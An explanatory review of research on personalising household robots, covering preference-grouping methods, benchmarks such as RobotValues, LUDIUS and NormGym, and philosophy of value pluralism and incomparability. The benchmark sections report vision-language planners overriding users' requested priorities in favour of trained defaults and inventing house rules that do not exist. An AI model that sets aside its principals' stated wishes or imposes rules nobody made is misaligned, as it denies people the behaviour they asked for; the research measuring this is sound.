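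Without labelling errors, PREC with three or five groups scored highest on all three measures in all four tasks. It beat a single shared model, separate individual models, and versions of the learned-code and hidden-variable methods. The pattern mostly held when the researchers added errors. The comparison with the hidden-variable method is not entirely fair, because Kim and colleagues had to rebuild that method for good-or-bad labels and simplified parts of it.

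Group models perform best here because each person has given so little feedback. An individual model learns from only 50 labels, and at the higher error rate about 14 of them have changed. With three groups of ten, each group model learns from 500 labels, so one user's mistake matters less, and the labels cover many more kinds of movement than any one member has judged. A single model for everyone learns from all 1,500 labels, but they contradict one another.

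PREC's advantage disappears as people give more feedback. In Hopper, Kim and colleagues varied the number of labels from 10 to 500 per user. PREC was well ahead of individual models at 10 to 50 labels, but at 500 the individual models had the highest utilitarian and Nash welfare. The single shared model did surprisingly well for the worst-off users when labels were scarce, then got much worse between 100 and 500 labels. A robot that stays in a home for years could collect 500 reactions, although it is hard to imagine anybody labelling that many clips of a robot clearing plates.

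Some of PREC's success comes from how the researchers designed the simulated users. Each one judged clips by a weighted sum of three features and applied the same threshold. Real people may care about features that nobody listed, or apply a rule in one situation and drop it in another. The labelling errors were also random, whereas a real person might always give the answer her parents-in-law expect.

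### The safety case for a few policies

Testing is easiest with a single policy but still manageable with a few. If every policy had to pass 1,000 test scenes, five policies would take 5,000 tests, while a separate policy for each of 100,000 homes would take 100 million. A developer may therefore prefer a few policies even when there is plenty of feedback.

Kim and colleagues give the example of powered leg exoskeletons, which help people with impaired movement to walk. In the United States, medical versions are prescription devices, and their makers must provide software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A maker that trained a new policy for every patient might have to repeat much of this work.

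Ivanov and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Personalized Reinforcement Learning with a Budget of Policies*, made the same argument about self-driving cars and the artificial pancreas, a device that controls blood sugar. They propose that the developer train a fixed number of policies in a simulator, a regulator examine them, and each user get the one that suits them best. Like PREC's, their training method alternates between improving the policies and reassigning users, but it assigns users by how well each policy serves them rather than by how well a reward model explains their labels. In their simulations, even a few policies gave users much of the benefit of personalisation.

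The number of policies is a crude measure of risk. A single policy that takes a personal code as input can behave in many ways, and testing it with an average code reveals little about how it behaves with unusual ones. But a developer can sometimes approve a whole range of settings at once. If tests show that a robot is safe at every distance between 0.6 m and 2 m, it can use any distance in that range without further tests. This works for simple settings like distance or speed, but it is much harder for a policy that decides what to do with a hot pan.

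### People who fall between groups

The main objection to using only a few groups is that they serve some people badly. Suppose a user's labels fit the first group only slightly better than the second, so that each label is on average 1.1 times as likely under the first. After 50 labels the ratio is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and the formula gives the first group a probability of 99%. But the user is still nearly halfway between the two groups, so the first group's policy may suit her poorly despite the high probability.

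PREC's results suggest that it serves some users poorly. In the Ant task, average satisfaction across the versions with two, three and five groups was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.17 among the worst-off 30% of users. Some of those users may have wanted movements that no policy could produce, so the grouping isn't necessarily the cause. Ivanov and Ben-Porat acknowledge a related problem with their own method, which may distribute welfare unevenly because it maximises the total.

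PAL can describe someone who falls between groups as a mixture, such as 40% one prototype and 60% another. But each mixture is a new reward model and may need a new policy, so the developer again has many policies to validate. It takes less work to let people try the approved policies and switch if they don't like the one they got, or to give each person a group's policy with a few adjustable settings that the developer has already tested. Neither option helps someone whose needs are far from every group's, so the developer would have to find such people and add a group for them.

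### Groups that weigh the same values differently

A good-or-bad label doesn't show why somebody liked a clip. Two passengers may agree that one drive was safer than another but disagree about whether the extra safety was worth the delay. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) separate these judgements in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They ask each person which of two courses of action better fits each value, and which they prefer overall.

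The method learns one score per value from the answers about values, and everybody shares these scores. It learns groups of people, and a set of weights for each group, from the overall preferences. Suppose a fast drive scores 0.9 for getting there and 0.4 for safety, and a slow drive scores 0.5 and 0.8. A group that gives getting there a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 scores the fast drive 0.75 and the slow one 0.59. A group with the weights reversed scores them 0.55 and 0.71. The groups prefer different drives but agree about which is safer, and a developer can see from the weights why they disagree.

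Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues decide how many groups to keep by balancing how well each group's weights predict its members' preferences against how different the two most similar groups are. They also train a single policy that takes a group's weights as input, so it behaves differently for each group.

The method was tested on simulated people. In a firefighting task, 15 agents shared five different sets of weights on professionalism and saving lives at all costs. The method found four or five groups and predicted 97% of the preferences in the test data, against 92% for an earlier method. In a driving task, 28 agents shared 14 different sets of weights on arriving, safety and comfort. The method found only four to six groups and predicted 91% of the preferences, against 89% for the earlier method. Sometimes two groups with different weights behaved the same way, so separating them had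 no benefit.

The team's earlier paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), involved no robots but used real people's choices from a Swiss survey, in which 388 travellers each chose nine times between two train routes. A single set of weights on time, cost and comfort matched 80.7% of the choices, and three groups with separate weights matched 84.5%. One group of about 262 travellers cared mostly about comfort, another of 88 mostly about time, and the third, of 38, mostly about cost.

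That is a modest gain, and the groups may reflect a hidden context, the purpose of the trip, rather than types of person. People on business trips made up 23% of the group that cared about time but 9% of the whole sample. Shoppers made up 16% of the group that cared about cost and 8% of the sample. The same woman might pay for a fast train to a meeting on Monday and take a cheap one to the shops on Saturday. A system that assigned her permanently to one group would be wrong about one of those trips. A home robot could make the same mistake by classing someone as impatient after serving her only on weekday mornings.

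Both papers also assume that people broadly agree on what each value means. The 2025 paper acknowledges that this assumption may fail in multicultural societies. It can also fail within one household, if the husband thinks a robot is safe as long as it moves slowly and his wife thinks it is safe only when the children are out of the room. They would then disagree about the safety scores themselves, and no choice of weights could represent that disagreement.

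### Personalisation with real people

Researchers have been sorting real people into groups for robots since well before PREC, mostly in simple tasks. In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014), 18 people worked with a robot to place screws and drill them in. From 54 demonstrations, the method found two types of worker. One type wanted the robot to wait until all the screws were in place before drilling. A human expert, looking at the data separately, labelled this type "safe" and the other "efficient". The groups were easy to find because the two types behaved very differently. *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks* (2021) looked for a small set of dominant preferences in longer assembly jobs, where people can differ in the order of many steps.

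*Improving through Interaction* (2026) reviews earlier studies showing that adapting to such groups can make assembly more efficient. It also notes that people want to keep control over how a robot helps them, and that a fully autonomous assistant can make them feel less in charge. A robot that assigns its user to the right group without telling her may therefore still annoy her.

In some recent studies with people, researchers learn each person's preferences separately instead of grouping people. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) studied people with paralysis, who may find long lists of comparisons tiring. Participants described in their own words how fast an assistive robot should move, how often it should notify them and how far away it should stay. They judged the robot from videos, and a human operator controlled its arm, so the study did not test whether a robot could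 meet these preferences.

Exoskeleton researchers disagree about how much to use other people's data when fitting a device to a new wearer. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) learns only from the current wearer's live feedback, because collecting data from many people in advance is expensive. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) cites evidence that data from experienced wearers can speed up the search for settings that suit new wearers. Its own method shares one wearer's feedback between walking conditions while tracking which condition each answer came from. In two studies with people, the method reconstructed preferences from limited feedback better than pooling all the conditions did, but its advantage was less consistent at predicting new answers.

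*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) used a large set of invented users to find out which features of a text assistant's behaviour people tend to care about. In a test with 34 real people, participants chose the personalised reply in 62% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that population data can identify the features that matter but can't fully determine how each user wants them set. For example, a robot could learn from other households that people care when plates are cleared, but it would still have to find out whether a particular family prefers this early or late.

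People's preferences can also change because of the robot. As exoskeleton wearers get used to the device, the assistance they prefer can change. A wearer who fits one group on the first day may belong in another a month later, so the robot should keep checking which group fits the wearer.

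## Whether robots follow a value or house rule they would not choose

Suppose a robot has learned that the host at the allergy dinner cares more about her guests' privacy than most people do. This helps her only if it changes what the robot does. If a vision-language model plans the robot's actions, her preference may reach the model as an instruction, such as to put privacy first, and compete with the priorities the model learned in training. A model that strongly prioritises safety may announce the allergy despite the instruction.

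Han and colleagues tested this with RobotValues, the household scenes in which ten vision-language models tended to favour safety and accommodation over privacy. This time, they told the models which value to prioritise and checked whether the models complied.

### How the researchers made the scenes and labels

The researchers based each scene on a real person from one of 64 countries who had answered the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. One was a 53-year-old woman in a Libyan city who lived with her parents-in-law. The researchers gave a language model facts about the person's age, household, health and work, along with a room and a time of day. The model then wrote a situation in which a robot had to choose what to do next.

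A language model then proposed 17 actions for the robot, each meant to favour a different value. It wrote how each person affected would react to each action, and used these reactions to name the value that the action served most. These labels were quite specific, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence", so another model, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted them into ten broad categories, including safety, privacy, honesty and efficiency. An image generator drew the scene from the robot's viewpoint.

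GPT-5.4-mini also filtered out implausible scenes and actions, and one of the researchers spent about 30 hours checking the pictures. Of the 16,000 planned scenes, 54% remained, with 59,612 actions in total, or about seven per scene.

### When the requested value conflicts with the default

A request matched a model's default if the action the model usually chose already served the requested value; otherwise, it conflicted. The ten models chose correctly 65–80% of the time when the request matched, but only 13–25% when it conflicted. The table compares their average with three imaginary planners.

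| Planner | Request matches the default | Request conflicts with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the request | 100% | 100% |
| Always repeats its default | 100% | 0% |
| Picks at random | about 35% | about 20% |
| Average of the ten models | 74% | 19% |

Guessing alone doesn't explain the results, even though the 19% looks like guesswork, because a model that only guessed would also have scored about 35% on matching requests. Suppose a model did one of the three things in the table each time. To produce both averages, it would have to repeat its default about 49% of the time, pick at random 40% and follow the request 11%. This description is crude, because models don't always repeat their usual choice even without an instruction, but it suggests that the instruction often moved a model away from its default without leading it to the right action.

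A robot can therefore seem obedient to its host for months. If she asks it to put safety first and its planner already favours safety, she will see it comply and may assume it would follow a request for privacy just as well. She would learn otherwise only when the two values conflicted.

This is likely to happen with privacy. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models protected privacy too little, although they were too cautious about carrying out tasks. Letting them reason at length before answering often made the results worse. A robot's task is even harder if it has to find the private things itself. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (2026) points out that a model can read a sensitive object's name in a written list, but a robot has to spot the object in a cluttered room.

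### Recognising a value and switching to it

A planner can fail a conflicting request because it doesn't recognise which action serves the requested value, or because it recognises the action but still doesn't switch to it. To tell these causes apart, Han and colleagues showed the models an action and asked which value it served most directly. They asked five times and took the most frequent answer.

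Models that recognised the value followed conflicting requests more often, but still only 16–29% of the time, so better recognition alone would not fix most of the failures. Some of the remaining failures may still be recognition errors, since a model can name the value behind one action and wrongly rate another action as serving it better.

More specific requests helped a little. When the researchers replaced the broad categories with the original detailed labels, every model did better on conflicting requests, and the average rose from 19% to 25%. These figures probably understate the improvement, because fewer actions fit a detailed label, so a random choice would succeed less often. A host would probably get better results by telling the robot not to mention a guest's health at the table than by telling it to value privacy, though these models would still usually fail.

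### What training changed

Han and colleagues then trained one of the smallest models, Qwen3-VL-2B, on 70% of the scenes. Each training example gave it a scene, a list of actions and a value to prioritise, and the correct answer was the action labelled with that value. On scenes it had not seen, its accuracy when the requested value conflicted with its old default rose from 18% to 78%. Its accuracy on all requests was also 78%, so such conflicts no longer made much difference.

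A model with about two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could learn to set its default aside once training rewarded this, so the original failure was not a fixed limit of small models. Before that, developers had presumably never trained it for this task.

The model may have learned something narrower than following people's values, though. The new scenes came from the same process as the training scenes and were labelled by the same kinds of model, so part of the gain could come from learning how those models sort actions into categories. When Han and colleagues had the trained model choose chatbot responses that expressed a given value, its accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 53.5%. Easier steering also creates a risk, because a planner that will set aside any default can be told to neglect safety, so its makers have to decide which instructions it should refuse.

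### Reversed house rules

A household may give its robot a concrete rule instead of a value. If the rule is common, such as serving elders first, a robot that obeys it may be following the rule or doing what it would have done anyway. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *LUDIUS* by reversing the rules.

The LUDIUS benchmark puts a vision-language model in control of a simulated household robot. The model receives images of the rooms and the residents' words, then chooses the robot's actions, such as speaking, fetching an object or handing it over. The benchmark has 750 scored episodes. In 100 of them, a family celebrates Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, under household rules that the robot receives in writing. Most of the leading commercial models passed 77–87% of the Seollal episodes. The much older GPT-4o passed 37%, and open-weight models passed 27–72%.

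For 11 of the episodes, the researchers wrote a version with the opposite rule, so the robot had to serve children before elders, or hand an elder something with one hand instead of both. Across seven commercial models, there were 57 cases in which a model had passed under the original rule. The researchers ran the same model under the reversed rule in each case, and it passed again in 56. In the remaining case, Gemini 4 Argon used up its allowance of calls by repeatedly searching its memory, so that failure doesn't show a preference for the familiar custom.

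Models acting from habit would have kept serving Grandpa first and failed, so the result is strong evidence that they read the rules, at least in episodes they could already pass. It is weaker evidence about how they would treat rules that are hard to accept. Serving the children first harms nobody, but a rule against interrupting dinner for any reason would conflict with a planner's tendency to put safety first, as the requests in RobotValues often did.

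Models sometimes failed Seollal episodes even when they followed the house rule. In one episode, Emma wants something filling before an exam, and a house rule says that nobody eats seaweed soup before one. In four of the failed runs, the robot avoided the soup but never gave her the rice cakes she was allowed to have. In two of those four, it told her that the ceremonial food was off limits, although Grandma had already lifted that restriction by saying that everyone could share it.

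A robot also has to carry out what it decides. Kim and colleagues scored the decision separately and found that GPT-4o chose an appropriate response in 56% of the Seollal episodes but passed only 37%. Across the benchmark, GPT-4o and some of the weaker open models often wrote a polite reply without issuing the command to speak, so the residents heard nothing. For the best models, the gap between choosing an appropriate response and passing was only a few percentage points.

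### Rules that nobody states

Families rarely write their rules down. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planners would follow ordinary norms without being told, in 550 simulated scenes where the robot could reach its goal politely or rudely. For example, it could wait in a queue or push past it, and ask before taking somebody's belongings or just take them. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors, reached the goal 67.4% of the time but followed the norm only 24.7%.

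Reminding the planners of the general kind of norm, such as traffic rules, improved compliance, and stating the exact rule improved it further. The planners could often comply but had not detected that the situation required it. Zhao and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro a list of general norms from a large database, but this helped less than a plain description of the relevant objects and their locations. For example, a robot given a rule against entering private rooms still has to identify which doors lead to them.

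Those norms are widely known, so a model could have met them in training. A family's own habits are different, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested whether models could learn rules that they had no way of knowing. They invented 50 arbitrary norms of four kinds:

- Access norms limit where anyone may go. One forbids leaving through the left door.
- Procedure norms govern how or when a person may act, for instance by allowing movement only on even-numbered turns.
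- Coordination norms depend on what others are doing. Most of them give the queue at the counter an odd shape, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation norms determine who gets what, for example by giving people in orange, green and blue shirts separate seating areas.

A model controls a newcomer in a simple grid-shaped café with five to nine other characters. The newcomer can break the norm at any time, but any character that does so loses points and is marked with a red cross for one turn. After 200 turns, the model starts new test episodes with its best guess at the norm. The researchers designed these episodes so that the shortest route to the goal always breaks the norm, and the model succeeds only if it finishes its task without a violation.

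Claude Opus 5 succeeded 55.3% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%, while none of the four smaller open models exceeded 4%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm instead of having it work the norm out, its success rate rose to 90.7%, eliminating about five sixths of its failures. People reached 88%, but that figure uses the best performer on each norm and covers only 25 of the norms.

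The models' guesses about the rules improved most after their own violations, less after seeing somebody else's, and hardly at all after watching people behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, believed at one point that it must keep its distance from characters in other groups. It kept believing this while others made 173 moves that broke the supposed rule without penalty, and stopped only after it was penalized for a move of its own. Most human participants said they had learned either mainly from watching others or from that and their own mistakes together.

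In a home, a robot that learns this way would have to offend people to find out what they object to. A considerate guest who sees a child scolded for wearing shoes on the carpet takes off their own shoes, but a robot that ignored the scolding would walk across the carpet too. Some mistakes, such as revealing someone's allergy to others, can't be undone.

Models can also learn rules that don't exist. When the researchers broke Claude Opus 5's final guesses into separate rules, they found that 43% were neither stated nor implied by the true norm. Some of these rules, for example, banned everyone from certain areas. A household robot that believed such a rule might avoid a room for months without the family ever learning why.

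Training helped much less here than in RobotValues. Li and colleagues trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same kind. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7% at best, and it still learned almost nothing from other characters' behaviour. It seems much easier to teach a model to choose an action that fits a stated value than to teach it to discover a norm, although the two experiments used different models and training methods.

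### How far the results apply to real homes

None of these tests used a physical robot. RobotValues is the least like a real home, since each scene is a single still picture and the planner doesn't see how anyone responds to its choice. At a real dinner, a host whose request was ignored could repeat it more firmly or raise a hand. The researchers designed the scenes so that reasonable people could disagree about what to do. If such conflicts are rare in homes, a robot that fails four in five conflicting requests might still please its owners on most days.

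The value labels are another weak point because they are based on reactions that a language model imagined. Two of the researchers checked about 100 annotations and agreed closely with the automatic filter about which to accept, but the respondents from 64 countries supplied only their circumstances and did not judge what the robot should do. A Libyan woman who asked for privacy might think an action respects her privacy when the dataset labels it as accommodation. It would help to know how often people from each country pick the action that is correct according to the labels.

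Multiple choice could make the task easier than real planning because the discreet option is already listed, whereas a planner in a home has to come up with it. It could also make the task harder, because the researchers told the model that wrote the actions to avoid any that would satisfy all the competing values at once. That could rule out compromises like speaking quietly to the host, which protects the guest and keeps her health private from the other diners. A good planner might avoid many conflicts by finding such an action.

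The models in RobotValues were also small. Those whose names state a size have between two and eight billion parameters. Han and colleagues left out general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT to focus on models that roboticists use. They considered Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, but cost and usage limits made it impractical to run on every picture. The LUDIUS results suggest that the best current models would follow instructions far better, but those models received concrete rules instead of broad values, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models themselves. Small models will still matter if owners want a robot that plans on board instead of sending pictures of their home to a data centre.

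LUDIUS is closer to daily life because its robot acts and the residents respond. But the residents are simulated, the Seollal rules belong to one invented family, and Kim and colleagues say that reversing those rules doesn't show that the models would adapt to other households or cultures. In NormGym, every violation brings an immediate, public penalty. A real family may say nothing at the time and complain a week later, which would make its rules harder to learn.

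Before delivering a robot, a manufacturer could run the reversal test by giving the planner a household's rule and then the opposite rule in the same scene, and checking that the robot's action changes. Rules that oppose the planner's defaults would need the most testing, because following rules that match those defaults doesn't show that the robot can follow others.

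## Value pluralism, relativism and the case against a single norm

Even if a robot can follow opposite rules in different homes, its makers still have to decide whether one rule is better. Suppose a company sells care robots in two communities. In the first, people expect relatives and carers to check on an elderly parent at night in case he has fallen. In the second, people expect everyone to stay out of a closed bedroom unless the person inside calls. The company could program one rule for everyone or have its robots follow the local norm.

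Someone might defend the local norms like this: people disagree about closed doors, so several values must be at stake, so the right rule depends on the culture, so outsiders should let each community do as it likes. This argument strings together four claims:

- People disagree about right and wrong. Surveys and fieldwork can test this.
- There are several genuine basic values, such as safety and privacy, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. This view is value pluralism.
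- Moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a culture or standpoint. This view is relativism.
- We should not interfere when people act on moral judgements that we reject. This is a rule of tolerance.

Each claim could be true while the next is false.

### From disagreement to tolerance

Disagreement doesn't prove pluralism. As the philosopher David Wong points out in *Descriptive relativism* (1998), societies may put the same values into practice differently because their conditions differ. If the first community's houses have steep stairs and old people in the second all wear fall alarms, night checks would save lives in the first and mostly disturb sleep in the second. Relativists reply that different conditions can't explain some disagreements, such as whether to sacrifice one innocent person for the sake of a hundred. But even when values do conflict, one side could be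 mistaken. The argument for pluralism also needs the premise that both sides are responding to something genuinely valuable.

Pluralism doesn't imply relativism. Elinor Mason explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) that pluralism is a claim about what is valuable and doesn't depend on any theory of what makes moral judgements true. Safety and privacy could be genuine values everywhere, in which case a community that cared nothing for its old people's safety would be wrong. Weinstock writes in *Moral pluralism* (1998) that pluralists, unlike relativists, accept rational constraints on what can count as a moral value. A relativist needs a further premise, such as the claim that when values conflict, a community's own priorities determine what is true for its members.

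Christopher Gowans argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) that relativism doesn't justify tolerance. If moral truth depends on a society's standards, then "people ought to be tolerant" may be false in a society that prizes conformity. Wong once suggested adding the premise that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, facts and logic may give the first community no reason to accept the closed-door rule, so under Wong's premise the company should not impose it. But that premise is already a rule of tolerance, and Wong derived it from Kant, who rejected relativism.

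Some psychological studies have found that relativists tend to be more tolerant, but this psychological tendency doesn't show that relativism logically implies tolerance. People who think moral truth is the same everywhere can also defend tolerance, for instance with the arguments of John Locke or John Stuart Mill.

### One basic value or several

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, Isaiah Berlin argued for pluralism from ordinary experience. People have to choose between ends that are equally ultimate, and nothing guarantees that all good things are compatible. Justice can conflict with generosity, and loyalty to the public with loyalty to friends. Berlin thought that belief in a final harmony had helped tyrants justify enormous sacrifices. He also objected to grading all values on one scale, which is roughly what a reward model does, because this would make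 moral decision "an operation which a slide rule could, in principle, perform".

Berlin's examples show that values conflict, but it doesn't follow that every conflict lacks a right answer. He accepted that we are right to compel children to be educated, although this restricts their freedom, because ignorance is worse for them than the restraint.

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross applied pluralism to duties. He held that there are several prima facie duties, each binding unless a weightier one overrides it. Suppose a father moves in with his daughter after a fall. She has promised him that nobody will enter his room at night, but now she worries that he will fall again. She has a duty to keep her promise and a duty to prevent harm. On Ross's view, as Mason describes it, these duties share nothing that could serve as a measure of both.

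Monists say that there is only one basic value, such as well-being, and that other things matter because they contribute to it. On this view, safety and privacy both make the father's life go better, and the daughter has to work out how much each contributes. Monists can explain quite complicated trade-offs with one basic value. Suppose the father sleeps for eight hours, is equally likely to fall at any moment, and can't call for help once he has fallen. With n evenly spaced checks, he would wait on the floor for an average of 4/(n + 1) hours. The first check reduces the wait from four hours to two, while the tenth reduces it by only about two minutes. If every check disturbs him equally, one may be worthwhile and ten too many.

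Pluralists such as Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams answer that we can reasonably regret what we gave up even when we chose correctly. The daughter may be right to order a check and still regret the broken promise. If well-being were all that mattered, she would seem to have nothing to regret, because she chose more of it. Thomas Hurka, defending monism, replies that someone who gives ten units of pleasure to one person instead of five to another can still regret that the second person got none. Mason considers this a fair explanation of regret but doubts that it explains moral regret, because a monist's moral verdict depends only on the total. She concludes that the two sides are at an impasse on this point.

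Monists also count simplicity in their favor, since they can explain why safety and privacy are values at all, while a pluralist may only be able to list them. Patricia Marino replies that an explanation with fewer principles is no better if there really are several values.

The company doesn't have to wait for philosophers to settle this. Mason distinguishes a criterion of right action from a procedure for making decisions. A monist who thinks only well-being matters can still build a robot that tracks safety and privacy separately, if the robot makes better decisions that way than by estimating well-being directly.

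### The small-improvement argument

Many conflicts between values have an obvious answer. If the father's room is on fire, the robot should go in. Other conflicts may involve incomparable options, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Philosophers' terms vary. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in *Incommensurable Values*, call such options incommensurable and reserve "incomparable" for options that stand in no positive relation of value at all.

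It is easy to confuse incomparable options with equally good ones, since in both cases neither is better. The small-improvement argument separates them. Suppose the robot can look into the father's room once a night or stay out and listen for a call. The family thinks it over carefully and decides that neither is better for him overall. The manufacturer then offers slightly quieter wheels, which make the nightly check a little less likely to wake him. The argument runs as follows:

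1. Looking in is neither better nor worse than staying out.
2. Looking in on quiet wheels is better than looking in on the old ones.
3. Looking in on quiet wheels is not better than staying out.
4. So looking in and staying out are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. If looking in and staying out were exactly tied, the new wheels would break the tie. Yet it would be odd for the family to choose between their father's safety and his privacy because of the wheels.

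The argument concerns only what is best overall. Andersson and Hsieh note that a comparison usually has to specify the respect in which one thing is better than another. Looking in is clearly better for safety and staying out for privacy, so two people who disagree may both be right if one means safety and the other means privacy.

### Parity, ignorance and vagueness

Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows. Ruth Chang (2002) accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equally good, but thinks they may still be comparable. *The possibility of parity* proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, called being "on a par".

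Chang's main example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their arts are so different that it would be strange to call them exactly equal. She then imagines a long line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor because he is more creative. Chang holds that one small difference of a single kind can't make a comparable pair incomparable. Working back along the line, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too, so a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal must hold between them.

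Arguments built from many small steps can go wrong, though. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, but removing enough grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument has the same fault because "is comparable with" is vague. Chang anticipated this objection and denied that the phrase is vague, but Elson finds her defence unconvincing.

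A simpler reply is that one option is better, or the two are equal, and the family doesn't know which. The first premise is then unproven, because the family has shown only that neither option *seems* better. People are often ignorant of what is good for them, so this reply doesn't need a new relation of value. But it is hard to see what fact the family is missing. They could learn the father's exact chance of falling and exactly how each arrangement would make him feel, and still be unable to rank the two. A defender of this reply has to say that there is also a hidden fact about how much his privacy is worth.

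John Broome and others think the difficulty arises because the word "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that looking in is better than staying out. This view is attractive because everyone already accepts that words can be vague. Broome also argued that vagueness and incomparability can't coexist, but Andersson and Hsieh report that critics have found many counterexamples to the principle behind that argument.

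These theories give a robot different reasons to hesitate. If the family doesn't know which option is better, more information might settle the question, and the robot could look for it. If the options are on a par, the search would be wasted. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's definition, two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. The father could then want the nightly check and his daughter could oppose it without either making a mistake.

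Under one rule, which Andersson and Hsieh attribute to Amartya Sen, a choice is justified as long as no alternative is better. If neither option is better, the robot could therefore do either, but it should not keep switching. Suppose the family starts with nightly checks on quiet wheels, then decides that the robot should stay out, and returns the wheels. A month later they go back to checks, on the old wheels. They never switched to a worse option, but they ended up with something worse than they started with. Chang suggests that committing to one of two options on a par can create a new reason to stick with it, which would avoid this problem. A robot could do something similar by remembering what the father chose and changing course only when he does.

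### Testing the case against a single score

The argument against giving every option one score has three premises:

1. Basic values conflict.
2. Some of these conflicts have no uniquely right ranking.
3. A single score always imposes a ranking.

If all three are true, it seems to follow that a single score misrepresents some conflicts between values.

A monist will reject the first premise as it stands, because a single basic value has nothing to conflict with. But a monist can accept that safety and privacy conflict in everyday choices, which are the ones the robot has to make. Chang suggests that options could be incomparable even under monism, if the one basic value varied in quality as well as quantity. The argument therefore doesn't depend much on whether pluralism is true.

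It depends far more on the second premise, which some pluralists reject. James Griffin argued that we can rank very different goods by their worth to a person's life without assuming that they contain different amounts of the same thing. If he is right, a single score could record the correct ranking even though there are several basic values. People who explain hard cases by ignorance will also reject the premise, because they think a right ranking exists but nobody has found it. People who explain hard cases by vagueness can accept a weaker version, that no ranking is definitely right. The small-improvement argument supports the premise in cases like the father's bedroom but not in cases like the fire, and nobody knows how many household conflicts are of each kind.

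The third premise is true of any score that is an ordinary number, since two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If looking in and staying out had the same score, the problem would remain, because the quieter wheels would break the tie.

The Bradley-Terry formula makes this failure measurable. Suppose that over many evenings the daughter chooses looking in over staying out half the time, and looking in on quiet wheels over looking in on the old ones 99% of the time. The first result gives looking in and staying out equal scores, and the second gives looking in on quiet wheels a score 4.6 higher. The formula then predicts she will choose looking in on quiet wheels over staying out 99% of the time. If she still chooses it only about half the time, no set of three scores can fit her answers.

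Such answers would be evidence against the single score, but they wouldn't prove that the options are incomparable. The daughter may just be unsure how much privacy matters to her father, and so waver from day to day about whether the robot should go in at all. She would still choose quiet wheels over the old ones every evening, because they are better however much he values privacy.

If a designer built in some indecision by having the robot ignore small differences in score, the robot would also ignore the small but clear difference between the two sets of wheels. Ranges of scores have a similar problem if the robot treats overlapping ranges as undecided, because the ranges for quiet and noisy checks would overlap almost completely. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang proves mathematically that intervals of value cannot represent options on a par.

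Someone can accept all three premises and still object to the conclusion. The robot has to act at three in the morning, and a score of 1.1 against 1.0 might only be a way to choose going in tonight, without implying that going in is morally better. Mason's distinction between criteria and procedures supports this objection. If all the score did was pick an action when neither was better, it would be as harmless as a coin toss.

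However, reward models also score new cases. If the 0.1 comes from a weight that slightly favours safety over privacy, the same weight will affect what the robot does about a camera in the bathroom or a visitor's medicines. A robot that treats the higher score as settling the matter also has no reason to ask the father what he wants, or to knock first and record nothing to make up for the privacy he loses. The objection is therefore a good argument against banning single scores, but designers still need some other record of which conflicts the score has settled arbitrarily.

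The argument is also weaker against single norms than against single scores. Even when no rule is uniquely right, people may need to follow the same one, as they do when they pass each other in a corridor. The neighbours don't need a shared rule about the father's bedroom, because whether his robot looks in doesn't affect them. And one general norm can produce different behaviour in different homes. If the company told every robot to follow the resident's wishes about night checks, some would look in and others would stay out.

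### What each view implies for the two communities

How the company chooses between the two communities' norms depends partly on what it thinks their disagreement means. The table includes moral uncertainty, which means thinking there may be a right answer but not knowing what it is.

| View | Which norm is right? | Can a community be mistaken? | What should the designer do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monism | The one that produces more of the basic value, which may depend on local conditions | Yes, if another norm would produce more | Compare the results of both norms in each place |
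| Pluralism | Possibly both, if each gives safety and privacy reasonable weight | Yes, if it neglects a genuine value | Treat both as permissible and let other reasons decide, such as residents' wishes |
| Simple relativism | Each is right for its own community | Only about what its own standards imply | Find out which community's standards apply and follow them |
| Wong's pluralistic relativism | Each is right for its own community, within universal limits | Yes, if it breaks those limits or misapplies its own standards | Follow local priorities within the limits |
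| Moral uncertainty | Perhaps only one, but we don't know which | Yes, and so can the designer | Weigh the probabilities and the stakes, and look for more evidence |

Relativists can accept that the majority of a community is sometimes wrong, as long as they don't define moral truth as whatever the majority believes. Gowans notes that a relativist can instead tie moral truth to what the community's fundamental standards imply, which its members may have misunderstood. Perhaps the second community keeps bedroom doors closed out of respect for old people's wishes. If the old people there would rather have someone check on them, the norm is mistaken by the community's own standards.

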